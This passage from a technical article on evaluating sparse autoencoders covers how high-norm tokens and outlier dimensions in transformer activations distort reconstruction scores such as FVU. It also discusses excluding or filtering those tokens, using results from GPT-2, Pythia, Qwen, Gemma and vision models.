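In the untrained copies, the share stays between 4% and 5% throughout, so the dominance comes from training rather than the architecture or the texts. In the trained model, the share climbs through the early layers, stays near 93% from layer 3 to layer 6 and then declines. This matches how early blocks write a spike into the residual stream and late blocks cancel it. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also reports that massive activations emerge in the early layers of Pythia-160M. When residual connections were removed, massive activations still appeared early but mostly did not reach later layers.

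The clearest evidence about the cause comes from the final normalisation, which rescales every vector and reduces the PC1 share from 64% to 6%. If the activations had varied mainly along one direction for a reason other than high-norm tokens, the PC1 share would probably have stayed much higher after rescaling. An evaluator can run a similar test at any layer by dividing each centred vector by its length and recomputing the PC1 share.

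SAE researchers often choose middle layers, which are the worst affected in Pythia-160M. The last layer is not always safe either. In Pythia-1.4B the figure falls from 94% at layer 3 and 93% at layer 12 to 11% at the last layer, but in Pythia-160M it is still 64% at the last layer before the final normalisation.

### The answer changes with the model

The middle layers of Delisle and Tan's nine models also differ widely, with PC1 shares from 69% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Model size doesn't predict these differences well. Llama-3.1-8B is about as big as Qwen-2.5-7B, but its dominance factor is 31, compared with about 890 for Qwen. Within the Pythia family, the share rises from 82% at 70 million parameters to 96% at 1.4 billion and is about the same at 6.9 billion, while in Gemma-2 the larger model has the lower share. Anyone scoring an SAE on a new model should measure that model's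 share rather than assume it matches a related model's.

In vision transformers such as DINOv2, the high-norm tokens have no fixed position, so a histogram of norms will reveal them more easily than a plot of norm against position. Delisle and Tan cite Darcet and colleagues, who found that vision transformers reuse some background patches for internal computation, and that these patches have very long vectors. As a remedy, Darcet and colleagues added register tokens, which stand for no part of the image and give the model somewhere else to store intermediate results.

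Delisle and Tan added one such register to DINOv2-base to take over the activity of 50 neurons. They also tried redirecting only 2 neurons and tested a version of the model trained with four registers. In each case, they trained SAEs on the patch vectors at layer 8, leaving out the registers.

| Version of DINOv2-base | Largest ÷ median norm | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content ÷ total |
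|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57 | 96% | 0.013 | 0.343 | 26 |
| Register added, 2 neurons redirected | 19 | 76% | 0.085 | 0.349 | 4.1 |
| Register added, 50 neurons redirected | 2.3 | 4% | 0.415 | 0.429 | 1.03 |
| Trained with four registers | 1.7 | 4% | 0.428 | 0.441 | 1.03 |

The norm ratio, the PC1 share and the gap between the two scores fall together, and training with registers has nearly the same effect as redirecting 50 neurons. The experiment used only 512 training images and 128 test images, all very small, so the absolute scores may not hold for other image data.

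### Dimensions that are large on every token

An outlier dimension is easy to mistake for a spike in a histogram of activation values, because both appear as a cluster of huge values far from the rest. Unlike a spike, an outlier dimension is large on nearly every token, and it affects an SAE's score differently.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied outlier dimensions because they wanted to know why many SAE features never activate on any input. They examined 454 combinations of model and layer, from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Their measure compares the size of the mean activation with the spread around it:

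$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation vector and $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations, one per dimension. A $\gamma$ of 8 means the mean vector is eight times as long as the typical deviation from it.

High-norm tokens alone give a $\gamma$ well below 1. If a fraction $f$ of tokens share one very long vector and all the others are negligible, $\gamma$ is $\sqrt{f/(1-f)}$, or about 0.1 when $f$ is 1%. These tokens also produce a high norm ratio and a high PC1 share. A constant offset can raise $\gamma$ far above 1, but it gives a norm ratio close to 1 and does not change the centred PC1 share.

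A constant offset also leaves FVU alone. Adding the same vector $c$ to every activation shifts their mean by $c$ as well, so each token's distance from the mean stays the same. The SAE can absorb the shift by adding $c$ to its own offset $b$, which leaves the error unchanged too. Some studies, however, divide the error by the squared length of the activations, as *Deep Latents, Long Memory* does. The average squared length is $\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert \sigma \rVert^2$, so

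$$\text{uncentred score} = \frac{\text{FVU}}{1 + \gamma^2}$$

For the same SAE, the uncentred score is 10 times lower than FVU at $\gamma = 3$ and 65 times lower at $\gamma = 8$. An evaluator who sees an unusually good score should check which denominator it uses.

The offset also causes trouble when training starts. Before any training, feature $i$ responds to an activation $x$ with the value

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

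where $w_i$ is a random direction. The $w_i \cdot \mu$ term is the same for every token, and only the other term depends on the text. If $w_i$ points away from a long $\mu$, the sum is negative on every token and the feature never activates. Under the assumption that the text-dependent term is roughly normally distributed, Simon and colleagues derive the share of features that start out dead in this way as $\Phi(-C/\gamma)$. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $C$ is 4.26 for a test on 100,000 tokens. That gives 2% at $\gamma = 2$ and 30% at $\gamma = 8$, with a ceiling of 50%.

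TopK SAEs have many more dead features, because the features most closely aligned with $\mu$ are selected on every token. With 8,192 features and 64 active, the predicted share of dead features approaches 99%. Across the 454 combinations, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of features that were always negative and 0.89 with the share that TopK never selected.

Training repairs this slowly, since the SAE has to learn $\mu$ through its offset $b$. In three badly affected models, $b$ had captured less than 0.3% of the mean after 100,000 steps. Mean-centring avoids this delay by setting $b$ to the mean activation before training. It cut the share of features dead at initialisation from 83% to nearly zero in the protein model ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 features also captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, against 73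 for an uncentred one with 8,192 features.

Mean-centring hardly changed the results for GPT-2 and Pythia, which have a low $\gamma$. In both models, PC1 holds more than 80% of the variance in the middle layers, so centring clearly does not remove the distortion from high-norm tokens. If one token in a hundred has a spike, subtracting the mean moves the spike by only about 1% of its length.

High-norm tokens can, however, corrupt the measurement of an offset. They inflate $\sigma$ much more than $\mu$, which hides a real offset, so Simon and colleagues normalise each token's vector before computing $\gamma$. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, this raised $\gamma$ by a median factor of 5.3 across layers. Without it, the layers with the higher $\gamma$ tended to have fewer dead features, the reverse of the true relationship. (The formula for the uncentred score needs $\gamma$ without this normalisation.)

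The mean can also be a bad centre. In four of the 19 models, a few high-norm tokens made the mean vector 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. At one layer of DINOv3-B, centring on the mean raised the share of features that TopK never selected from 58% to 92%, while centring on the geometric median reduced it to zero. FVU should still use the ordinary mean in its denominator, because any other centre makes the denominator larger and the score look better.

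Some activations have a dominant direction that neither a nonzero mean nor differences in token norm explains. In the genomic model Evo1, Simon and colleagues found that 4 of 4,096 principal components held 99% of the variance even after they normalised each token. After centring, 73% of features were still dead at initialisation. Rescaling all the principal components to equal variance eliminated the dead features, but it also changed the SAE's training objective.

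### A debugging case

Real layers can mix these patterns, as OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* illustrates. The group was training TopK SAEs on Bird-MAE, a transformer for birdsong, and about 80% of the features were dead from the start. They took 300,000 activation vectors from layer 14 and compared a histogram of all the values with one from DINOv3, a model they knew to be well behaved. Bird-MAE had an extra cluster of huge values, all from dimension 296 of 1,024, which ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625. In one example, that dimension jumped to about 2,200 at the first feed-forward block and stayed large through the network, while the other dimensions mostly remained between −10 and 10.

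The norm checks would not have detected this, because one dimension supplies nearly all of the length and no token can be much more than 1.8 times as long as another. The PC1 share might well have detected it, because the dimension varies by up to 2,000 around its large mean. If its values were spread evenly over their range and the other dimensions stayed within ±10, PC1 would hold at least 78% of the variance even after centring. The PC1 coefficient would also correlate almost perfectly with the norm, even with no high-norm tokens. A high PC1 share and a high correlation therefore indicate spikes only when the norm ratio is also high.

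The group fixed this by recording activations after the normalisation that precedes the feed-forward block, where a learned scale close to zero suppresses dimension 296. SAE training then worked normally. However, the SAE no longer reconstructs the residual stream, so its FVU is not comparable with that of a residual-stream SAE. Measuring how much splicing in the reconstruction degrades the model's output also means inserting it at the feed-forward block's input, where it affects only that block.

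## Excluding positions from the evaluation

The simplest remedy for a layer with high-norm tokens is to leave those tokens out of the score. Evaluators keep the same SAE but compute the error and variance over only the remaining positions. They choose which positions to exclude in three ways. The first-position rule drops the first token of every text. The special-token rule drops the markers that the tokenizer adds, such as the BOS token. A norm cut-off drops every token whose activation norm exceeds a set multiple of the median norm.

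The first-position and special-token rules require only the list of tokens, but they rely on high-norm tokens appearing in predictable places. A norm cut-off detects high-norm tokens at any position, but it requires the activations and a threshold.

### Where the position rules work

Delisle and Tan tested the two position rules on 128 WikiText validation texts per model, each cut to at most 128 tokens. They refitted PC1 on the remaining tokens after each exclusion, so each share in the table is for the strongest direction in those tokens. Both rules apply in the last column.

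| Model | BOS token | All tokens | First position dropped | Special tokens dropped too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Default | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Default | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | Default | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Default | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Default | 99.87% | 99.68% | 99.68% |
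| Gemma-2-2B | Default | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Not added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Dropping one token per text solves the problem in GPT-2, and in Llama-3.1-8B with its usual BOS token. The remaining PC1 share of 3% to 4% is no more than Delisle and Tan found in untrained copies of Pythia-160M. The same rule barely changes the PC1 share in the Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B.

Whether the first-position rule is enough depends on where a model's massive activations occur. It can be enough for models such as GPT-2 and MPT, where Sun, Chen and colleagues found them only at the start of the text, but not for LLaMA2-7B or Mixtral, which also have them at punctuation. Adding a BOS token does not always help. *House of Cards* reports that in LLaMA2-7B, this moves the massive activations from the first word to the BOS token, but those at the first full stop remain.

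Running Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token does not remove the spike, because almost any token in first position produces one. In that run, PC1 still explains 91% of the variance after the first token is dropped, so the model must also have high-norm tokens later in the text.

The PC1 share makes these partial successes look smaller than they are, because it saturates near 100%. A more informative number is the ratio of the variance along PC1 to the variance in all other directions:

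$$r = \frac{w_1}{1 - w_1}$$

When high-norm tokens are rare, $r$ is roughly proportional to how many there are. Dropping the first position cuts $r$ by about four fifths in Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token (from 56 to 10), half in Pythia-1.4B (from 22 to 11) and three fifths in Qwen-2.5-7B (from about 770 to 310), so the first position accounts for about those shares of the dominance.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, an exclusion rule has to catch essentially every high-norm token. About 1.9% of its tokens are high-norm, or roughly 190 of the 10,093 in this test. If each contributes equally, missing one leaves $r$ at about 4, a PC1 share of 80%. A rule based on position is unlikely to be that accurate, so Qwen needs a norm cut-off.

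### Why Gemma needs the special-token rule

The Gemma-2-2B result looks odd because its BOS token comes first in every text, so the first-position rule should remove it. The likely cause is padding, the filler tokens added to shorter texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. Delisle and Tan dropped "array position zero", the first slot of each padded text. If the padding goes on the left, that slot holds a padding token in every text shorter than the limit, and the BOS token comes later and stays in the evaluation.

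According to smbslt3's forum question *Why does this model use left-padding by default?*, Gemma-2's tokenizer pads on the left by default. Delisle and Tan describe right padding for their SAE training data but do not say which side they used for this test. Their token counts can be used to check the side, though their paper does not include this check.

The Gemma run with a BOS token has 10,111 tokens, and the run without one has 10,033. Adding a BOS token makes a text one token longer unless the text already fills the 128-token limit, so the difference of 78 means that 78 of the 128 texts were shorter than the limit and about 50 filled it. With left padding, dropping array position zero removes the BOS token from only those 50 texts. With the other 78 BOS tokens still included, $r$ should fall from 3.3 to about 2.0, which gives a PC1 share of 66.7%, the same share that Delisle and Tan measured.

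They also ran the test with a 512-token limit, which none of the texts reached. If the padding is on the left, array position zero never holds a BOS token, so dropping that position should change nothing. The measured share was 70.8% both before and after dropping it.

Left padding therefore explains almost all of the Gemma result, and the error is easy to repeat. An evaluator who wants to drop the first token should locate it using the padding mask, which marks the real tokens, or the BOS token's identity. Even without the BOS tokens, Gemma-2-2B's PC1 share is 14.9%, so total FVU would still be about 15% below content FVU.

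### What a norm cut-off does to the headline score

Delisle and Tan set the cut-off at ten times the median norm in the training data, measuring norms from the mean activation. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* first discards the BOS token in models that have one, then drops tokens whose squared norm exceeds 20 times the layer's median squared norm, which corresponds to a norm about 4.5 times the median. This removes at most 0.4% of tokens in four of its five models and at most 0.9% in Pythia-160M.

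The exact cut-off usually matters little, but one of 20 times the median norm would miss almost all the high-norm tokens at layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, because their norms are 10 to 20 times the median.

The next table shows Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs scored twice, once on all tokens and once on only the tokens below the tenfold cut-off. The scores are averages over three training seeds on 64 validation texts, with about 4,500 tokens below the cut-off for each model, so they differ slightly from scores on the larger test set.

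| Model | Total FVU, all tokens | Total FVU, below cut-off | Increase | Content FVU, all tokens | Content FVU, below cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0043 | 0.094 | 22× | 0.137 | 0.136 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0091 | 0.129 | 14× | 0.221 | 0.229 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0004 | 0.0135 | 34× | 0.323 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.044 | 0.174 | 4× | 0.198 | 0.198 |

Excluding 1% to 3% of tokens makes total FVU 4 to 34 times higher. Content FVU barely changes in three of the models but falls by 14% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the high-norm tokens also have large errors outside PC1.

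Excluding a group of tokens raises total FVU only if the group's own FVU was lower than that of the remaining tokens, as it is for high-norm tokens in Delisle and Tan's SAEs. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, the cut-off changed the variance explained by less than 0.03 in every model except Qwen3-8B. In the other models, the excluded tokens must have carried little of the total squared length or had about the same relative error as the rest.

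### Recomputing the mean

Below the cut-off, total FVU is 0.094 and content FVU is 0.136 in GPT-2, and they are 0.0135 and 0.278 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The two should be nearly equal, because the tokens that created PC1 have been excluded. They probably differ because the evaluation still measured distances from the old mean, which the high-norm tokens had pulled away from the ordinary ones.

The size of this effect follows from a short calculation, which does not appear in Delisle and Tan's paper. Suppose the ordinary tokens have mean $m$ and an average squared distance $V$ from it. A fraction $p$ of all tokens are high-norm and lie a distance $a$ away from $m$ along PC1. The mean of all tokens then lies a distance $pa$ from $m$. Measured from that old mean, the average squared distance of the ordinary tokens is

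$$V + p^2a^2$$

The second term is the same for every ordinary token. It reflects where the old mean lies, not how the ordinary tokens vary, but FVU counts it as variance.

The PC1 share and $p$ are enough to work out how large the extra term is. The high-norm tokens create a variance of $p(1-p)a^2$ along PC1. If ordinary tokens hardly vary along PC1 and $V$ is about the variance in the other directions, then $r = p(1-p)a^2/V$, and so

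$$\frac{p^2a^2}{V} = r\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For GPT-2, $r$ is 30.7 and $p$ is 1.4%, so the false variance is 0.44 times the real variance. PC1 should therefore still appear to hold 0.44/1.44, or 30%, of the variance among the ordinary tokens. The measured scores provide a second estimate of this share, because the ratio of total to content FVU is almost exactly one minus the PC1 share when the SAE reconstructs PC1 well.

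| Model | High-norm tokens ($p$) | $r$, all tokens | Predicted PC1 share below cut-off | PC1 share implied by the two FVUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.40% | 30.7 | 30% | 31% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.87% | 25.4 | 43% | 44% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.88% | 892 | 94% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 1.3% | 3.5 | 4% | 12% |

The prediction is within about a percentage point for the first three models, even though $p$ and $r$ come from a different set of texts. It fails for Gemma-2-2B (where $p$ is estimated as one BOS token per text), probably because Gemma's ordinary tokens vary along PC1. Their strongest direction accounts for 14.9% of the variance even after refitting, so much of the 12% may be real variation among these tokens.

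In an independent check on GPT-2, no direction explained more than 3.9% of the variance after the first positions were excluded and PC1 was refitted. The 31% implied by the two scores therefore cannot come from variation among ordinary tokens.

This error can hide most of the benefit of excluding tokens. With a recomputed mean, GPT-2's total FVU would be about 0.136 instead of 0.094. Qwen-2.5-7B's would be roughly 0.25 to 0.28 instead of 0.0135, which lowers its variance explained from 98.6% to between 72% and 75%. The old mean also preserves the misleading ranking of the models. Qwen has the lowest total FVU of the four on all tokens. On tokens below the cut-off, it still has the lowest with the old mean but has the highest with the recomputed one.

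An evaluator should therefore choose the tokens first and then compute the mean from the tokens kept, except when splitting total FVU by token group, which needs the overall mean. The new mean should be used only in FVU's denominator. The SAE can keep subtracting the mean it used in training, because that is part of how it produces its reconstruction. After recomputing the mean, the evaluator usually doesn't need to project out a refitted PC1, which in GPT-2 would only remove 3.9% of the real variation from the score.

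The cut-off can also fail if norms are measured from the old mean. Each ordinary token then has a norm of at least about $pa$, and each high-norm token has a norm of about $(1-p)a$. Their ratio cannot be much more than $(1-p)/p$, which is 52 when $p$ is 1.9% but only 9 when $p$ is 10%. A tenfold cut-off on centred norms could therefore fail to exclude any tokens in texts of ten tokens or fewer that start with a high-norm token. Measuring the norm of the raw vector, as *Deep Latents, Long Memory* does, avoids this problem as long as the layer has no large constant offset.

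### Short texts and long texts

The effect of the three rules depends on the length of the evaluation texts. Delisle and Tan also applied them to the released SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M (32,768 features, 32 active per token), whose total FVU rises with text length. They dropped the first position from the shorter texts and the separator tokens from the longest ones.

| Length of piece | Tokens scored | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU |
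|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 87.6% | 0.024 | 0.194 |
| 128 | First position dropped | 80.0% | 0.040 | 0.203 |
| 512 | All | 66.6% | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 512 | First position dropped | 55.0% | 0.086 | 0.191 |
| 2,049 | All | 33.0% | 0.119 | 0.178 |
| 2,049 | Separators dropped | 31.6% | 0.122 | 0.178 |

Sequence length affects total FVU more than excluding the first position does. With that position excluded, total FVU still doubles between 128 and 512 tokens, so results at different lengths are not comparable. Pythia-160M also has high-norm tokens at other positions.

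The pattern across lengths is simple. The ratio $r$ is 7.1 at 128 tokens, 2.0 at 512 and 0.49 at 2,049, so it falls almost in proportion to the length. That is what one would expect if each piece had about the same number of high-norm tokens however long it was. For this model and layer, $r$ is roughly 1,000 divided by the piece length $T$, which gives

$$\text{FVU} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{1 + 1000/T}$$

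This fit reproduces the three total FVUs on all tokens to within about 10%. For the same SAE, it would give a total FVU of about 0.012 at 64 tokens, a tenth of the value at 2,049 tokens.

The constant of 1,000 will differ in other models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same reasoning gives about 60,000, so the PC1 share would fall to 50% only in texts of about 60,000 tokens. Long texts may also contain new high-norm tokens, so longer evaluation texts are not a practical substitute for a cut-off in that model.

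Studies that use short pieces of text get misleadingly low total FVUs when their SAEs reconstruct high-norm tokens well, and misleadingly high ones when they do not. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the paper that introduced a 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, uses 64-token pieces but rescales every token's vector to the same length before encoding, which removes most of the distortion from its scores. Without rescaling, a total FVU from 64-token pieces would not be comparable with one from longer texts.

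The relevant length is the average number of tokens per text, which can differ a lot from the stated limit. In the test of the position rules, raising the limit from 128 to 512 tokens reduced GPT-2's PC1 share only from 96.7% to 95.6%. The texts were WikiText paragraphs, and their average length rose from 77 tokens to just 100.

An SAE trained only on short pieces of text may do worse at reconstructing late positions in longer ones. Applying a norm cut-off at every length and recomputing the mean helps distinguish this real deterioration from the effect of a change in the number of high-norm tokens.

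### The case against exclusion

The main objection to these rules is that language models depend on the positions they remove. Delisle and Tan tested this by replacing each token's PC1 coefficient with its average over a separate set of texts, which removes the spikes. A second version used the average for the token's position. The table shows the model's next-token loss in nats (units based on the natural logarithm), where lower is better.

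| Model | Unedited | Overall average | Average for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

Removing the spikes badly damages Llama and ruins Qwen, while the same edit along a random direction changed the loss in these models by at most about 0.01. Some of the damage in Qwen may come from ordinary tokens, since the edit also moves each of them by the distance $pa$, several times their real spread. Even so, an SAE that failed at the high-norm tokens could score well on the other tokens and still be useless as a replacement for the activations.

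Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 SAE without high-norm tokens. It scored slightly better than the standard SAE on tokens below the norm cut-off (0.093 against 0.094), but the language model's loss was 1.2 nats higher with its reconstructions than with the standard SAE's. An evaluation that only excluded high-norm tokens would have ranked it above the standard SAE.

How much exclusion hides depends on the model. In GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, substituting the average activation for the position restores the loss almost exactly. The spike is therefore essentially a constant at a known position, and excluding it skips a test that a constant vector could pass. In Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the average is not enough because spikes also appear at positions that depend on the text. An SAE has to reconstruct these token by token, so excluding them skips a harder test. Position rules also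 fail in these two models, so a norm cut-off is most needed there, but using it alone also hides the most.

Averaging the error over all tokens is a poor way to catch failures on high-norm tokens. It does expose an extreme failure, such as the one behind the same GPT-2 SAE's total FVU of 3.53. But a few tokens dominate the score, and an error large enough to harm the language model can still be tiny next to a high-norm vector's squared length. Two separate measurements work better: FVU on ordinary tokens, and the increase in the language model's loss when reconstructions replace the activations at every position, including those excluded from the FVU. If the evaluator leaves the original activations in place at the excluded positions, an SAE that fails on high-norm tokens will pass both tests.

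Including the first position can also distort evaluations other than reconstruction error. Delisle and Tan ranked the features of GPT-2 SAEs by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each feature to zero. Only 5.5% of the top 50 had a close match in an SAE trained from a different random start. When they excluded the first position from the loss used for ranking, 70% had a close match, with no retraining. Most of the top features in the original ranking served the first token, and those features differ between training runs.

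Whether exclusion is appropriate also depends on what the SAE is for. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* studies feature persistence. For that purpose, the SAEs' failure on a few tokens in Qwen3-8B mattered much less than the fact that they explained more than 70% of the (uncentred) variance at every layer with high-norm tokens excluded. A study that replaces the model's activations with the SAE's output could not ignore that failure.

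## Leaving high-norm tokens out of training

Researchers can also drop high-norm tokens from the SAE's training activations. This changes the SAE itself, unlike dropping them only from the evaluation, which changes just the score. An SAE trained without these tokens may not be able to reconstruct them.

### What the tokens cost during training

An SAE trains on squared error, so high-norm tokens produce nearly all of the loss at first. If an SAE has learned only the mean activation, each token's loss is its squared distance from the mean. By the earlier estimates of the size and frequency of the spikes, high-norm tokens then account for about 95% of the loss in GPT-2 and 98% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In a training batch of 4,096 tokens, that share comes from about 57 tokens in GPT-2 and 77 in Qwen.

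A long vector also has a larger effect on the SAE for the same error. The gradient of one token's loss with respect to the feature direction $d_j$ is

$$-2\,z_j\,(x - \hat{x})$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's activation. GPT-2's high-norm tokens lie about 40 times as far from the mean as ordinary ones, so features that respond to the spike have very large activations. An error of a given size then moves their directions much further than it would on an ordinary token.

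Training on high-norm tokens also uses up active features. Nearly all the features active on these tokens have directions partly aligned with PC1, but very few of those active on ordinary tokens in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B do. PC1 also takes up little of the dictionary. Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 features per model that jointly reconstruct it, about 1% of the features in use. For a TopK SAE on these two models, dropping high-norm tokens from training should therefore bring only a small gain.

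The case for dropping high-norm tokens is stronger with BatchTopK, an SAE design that fixes the average number of active features per token over a batch instead of the number for each token. It keeps the largest activations in the batch, so a high-norm token can activate far more features than average. Suppose that 1.4% of tokens each activate 1,000 features, and the average is 64. The high-norm tokens then account for 14 of that average, which leaves about 51 features for each ordinary token. TopK avoids this problem by limiting every token to 64 features.

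### Training with a norm cut-off

Delisle and Tan tested the idea by training TopK SAEs only on activations below their tenfold norm cut-off and comparing them with the standard SAEs. The table gives the scores on tokens below the cut-off.

| Model | Total FVU, standard | Total FVU, filtered | Content FVU, standard | Content FVU, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0944 | 0.0930 | 0.136 | 0.134 |
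| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1287 | 0.1282 | 0.229 | 0.228 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.1739 | 0.1716 | 0.198 | 0.195 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0135 | 0.0167 | 0.278 | 0.343 |

In the first three models, filtering improved the reconstruction of ordinary tokens by at most 1.5%. A PC1 bypass, which keeps the high-norm tokens in training, came within 0.001 of the filtered SAE's content FVU in these models.

Filtering made Qwen-2.5-7B's content FVU 23% worse, although Qwen should have gained the most because its ordinary tokens lose the most features to PC1. The shifted mean probably contributed. Estimates from the published scores put it about 270 units from the centre of Qwen's ordinary tokens, which vary by only about 65 units around that centre. Delisle and Tan's description suggests that they subtracted this mean even when they filtered the training data. If so, every remaining token still had the same large displacement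 along PC1, and the SAE had to reconstruct it.

The SAE's offset $b$ is the natural place to store a constant, but it moves slowly. The optimiser, Adam, changes each entry by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 20,000 steps at 0.0003 can move an entry by about 6. In the few dimensions with massive activations, the entries of $b$ would have to move by a hundred or more. The features must therefore represent the rest of the constant, which is consistent with the 27 PC1-aligned features that Qwen's ordinary tokens use in the standard SAE. In the other three models, the displacement is smaller than the ordinary spread.

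This would explain why filtering didn't help on Qwen, but not why it gave worse results than standard training. It also suggests that the Qwen result is only weak evidence against filtering itself. Anyone who filters should recompute the mean on the remaining tokens before training, not only before scoring.

Filtering by position had a clearer benefit in a different test. Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs only on tokens after the first. Of the 50 features that mattered most to the language model's loss, 40% had a close match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 5.5% under standard training. But leaving out the first position when ranking the features did even better and required no retraining, so even this result is a weak reason to change the training data.

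### What a filtered SAE does with a spike

Filtering appears to do no harm when the SAEs are scored only on ordinary tokens. The next table shows the same SAEs' scores on all tokens. The loss columns give the language model's next-token loss, in nats, when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations at every position.

| Model | Total FVU, standard | Total FVU, filtered | Content FVU, filtered | Loss, standard | Loss, filtered |
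|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0043 | 3.53 | 76.9 | 4.11 | 5.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.044 | 6.44 | 24.3 | 3.04 | 3.77 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0091 | 0.080 | 1.85 | 3.20 | 3.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0004 | 0.315 | 253 | 2.50 | 2.87 |

The standard losses include the loss added by splicing in the standard SAE, which was 0.08 to 0.12 nats on a larger set of texts. Accounting for that, filtering multiplied the added loss by about 16 in GPT-2, 9 in Gemma-2-2B and 4 in the other two models.

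The filtered SAEs have a total FVU of 3.5 on GPT-2 and 6.4 on Gemma. If they only failed to reconstruct the spike and output something ordinary, total FVU would be about 1 at worst, so their output on high-norm tokens must be very long and point in the wrong direction.

In all four models, most of the FVU comes from directions other than PC1, from 69% in GPT-2 to about 98% in Qwen-2.5-7B. FVU on PC1 alone is about 1.1 in GPT-2 and 1.3 in Gemma, which is worse than predicting a constant, but below 0.01 in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen. Delisle and Tan do not report these figures, but they follow from their total and content scores. So the filtered SAEs for Pythia and Qwen reconstruct the spike's length well but add a lot of error in other directions. It is unclear why only these two can do this. Perhaps some training tokens below the cut-off still varied along PC1.

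The error outside PC1 is easier to explain. Before the SAE selects its 64 features, each activation is a linear function of the input. On a spike of length $a$ along PC1,

$$z_j \approx a\,(w_j \cdot v_1)$$

where $w_j$ is the direction to which feature $j$ responds and $v_1$ is PC1. Suppose that a feature has a small alignment of 0.05 with PC1. On a GPT-2 spike of length 3,000 its activation is about 150, twice the length of an ordinary activation vector. The SAE then adds 150 units of that feature's direction to its output, and nearly all of them point away from PC1. With 64 such features, the unwanted parts have to cancel one another.

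A standard SAE learns this cancellation because the training loss is very high when the parts don't cancel. For the features most aligned with PC1, Delisle and Tan added up the squared lengths of the parts outside PC1 and divided by the squared length of the sum of those parts. The ratio was 457 in Qwen, against 0.89 to 0.99 for random sets of features. A filtered SAE has no spikes to learn the cancellation from.

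### Why the language model needs the spikes

Badly reconstructing one or two tokens in a hundred raises the loss this much because the language model uses those tokens throughout the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues showed this by setting only four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, then letting the model run as usual.

| Model | Edit | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
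|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their average values | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their average values | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Guessing would score about 40% on these multiple-choice benchmarks, so the edited models did no better than chance. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages also did no harm, so the models need these values but work just as well when they don't vary with the text.

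The PC1 deletions described earlier replace each token's PC1 coefficient with an average, and they test the same thing for a whole direction. Delisle and Tan's results for all eight models show how much of the damage from using the overall average can be avoided by using a separate average for each token position. The last column is calculated from their losses.

| Model | Rise in loss, overall average | Rise in loss, average for the position | Damage undone |
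|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.01 | 0.00 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.004 | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.33 | 0.002 | 99% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.18 | 0.003 | 98% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.55 | 0.14 | 74% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.87 | 1.86 | 68% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.22 | 0.08 | 65% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.41 | 0.30 | 26% |

In the first four models, an SAE trained without the spikes could therefore use a stored PC1 coefficient for each position and lose almost nothing.

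In GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, the filtered SAE raised the loss by 1.2 and 0.73 nats over the standard SAE, more than deleting the PC1 signal did, so a constant would have been a better substitute than the SAE's output. In Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, the filtered SAE did less damage than deletion (0.31 and 0.36 nats), as expected if it still rebuilds the PC1 signal. The deletion and SAE experiments used different texts, but the gaps are large.

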